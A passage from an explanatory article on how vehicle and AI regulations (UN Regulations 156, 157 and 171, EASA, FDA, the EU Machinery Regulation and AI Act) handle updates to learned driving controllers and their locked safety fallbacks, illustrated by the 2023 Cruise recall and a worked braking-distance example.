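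Newer UN rules apply this system to automated driving. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's supervision, originally at up to 60 km/h and since 2023 at up to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. In January 2026 a UN working party backed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote scheduled for June. Under the draft, manufacturers would have to present a structured safety argument, undergo an audit of how they manage safety, and report on how their vehicles perform in service. That would suit learned controllers better than a fixed set of track tests, because an updated task policy could fail tests that the previous version passed.

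### A recall of a fallback manoeuvre

The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can change the software without prior approval. But if a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it has to notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days and carry out a recall, which may consist only of a software update.

The robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in this way in November 2023. A month earlier in San Francisco, a human-driven car had hit a pedestrian and thrown them into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the vehicle tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m).

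The defect was in the safety behaviour. The vehicle needed to stay where it was in this crash, although pulling over after a minor collision is often better than blocking a lane. The update made vehicles stay stopped in more kinds of crash.

Cruise estimated that, before the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. To rule out even a rate of one in 10 million miles with 95% confidence, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision. Any realistic test programme before locking the fallback would therefore probably have missed this fault. If Cruise had permanently frozen its fallback, every vehicle would have kept the fault.

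A rule that made the locked part very hard to change would therefore also delay fixes to it. US law avoids that delay by letting the manufacturer act first, but it also allowed the faulty version onto the road without outside approval of the software. Under Regulation 156, a change to a fallback covered by a type approval might have to wait for the authority, but the authority would also have had a chance to examine the original.

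### Can the locked part be assessed separately?

| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | What can be settled in advance | Effect of locking the safety part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | A new location, function, training method or computer | No learning in service | The whole network has to be frozen to qualify |
| FDA | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Specific changes in an authorised plan | Can simplify the impact assessment |
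| EU Machinery Regulation | An unplanned change that adds risk and requires certain new protection | Changes that the manufacturer planned | May remove the need for a notified body |
| EU AI Act | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Changes described in the technical documentation | Helps only as evidence |
| UN Regulation 156 | An update that affects a type approval | The manufacturer's update process | Helps if the update leaves the approval unaffected |

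The Machinery Regulation relies most clearly on the parts being separable, since a notified body may assess a built-in learning safety system without assessing the rest of the machine. EASA's safety net and Regulation 156 also depend on separation. Under Regulation 156, a manufacturer has to know which software belongs to which approval. The FDA's rules and the AI Act cover the device or system as a whole and do not rely on separation, though the manufacturer can use it as part of its argument.

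These assumptions hold for a filter with its own sensors, weights and processor, but not for a single network that turns camera images directly into steering and braking. An update meant to smooth the steering also changes the software that brakes the car, so the manufacturer has to consider both approvals each time. Freezing selected weights or training only an adapter would not remove that duty, because the point at which the car brakes can still change.

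Even a completely separate filter needs the check on dependent systems that Regulation 156 requires. For example, a filter might always brake 25 m from an obstacle and be validated for a vehicle with a top speed of 20 m/s. An update to the task policy then raises the top speed to 22 m/s without changing the filter. With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the vehicle now needs about 30 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at √(22² − 2·8·25) ≈ 9 m/s. A manufacturer would miss this problem if it compared only the filter's version numbers and didn't check what the filter assumes about the task policy.
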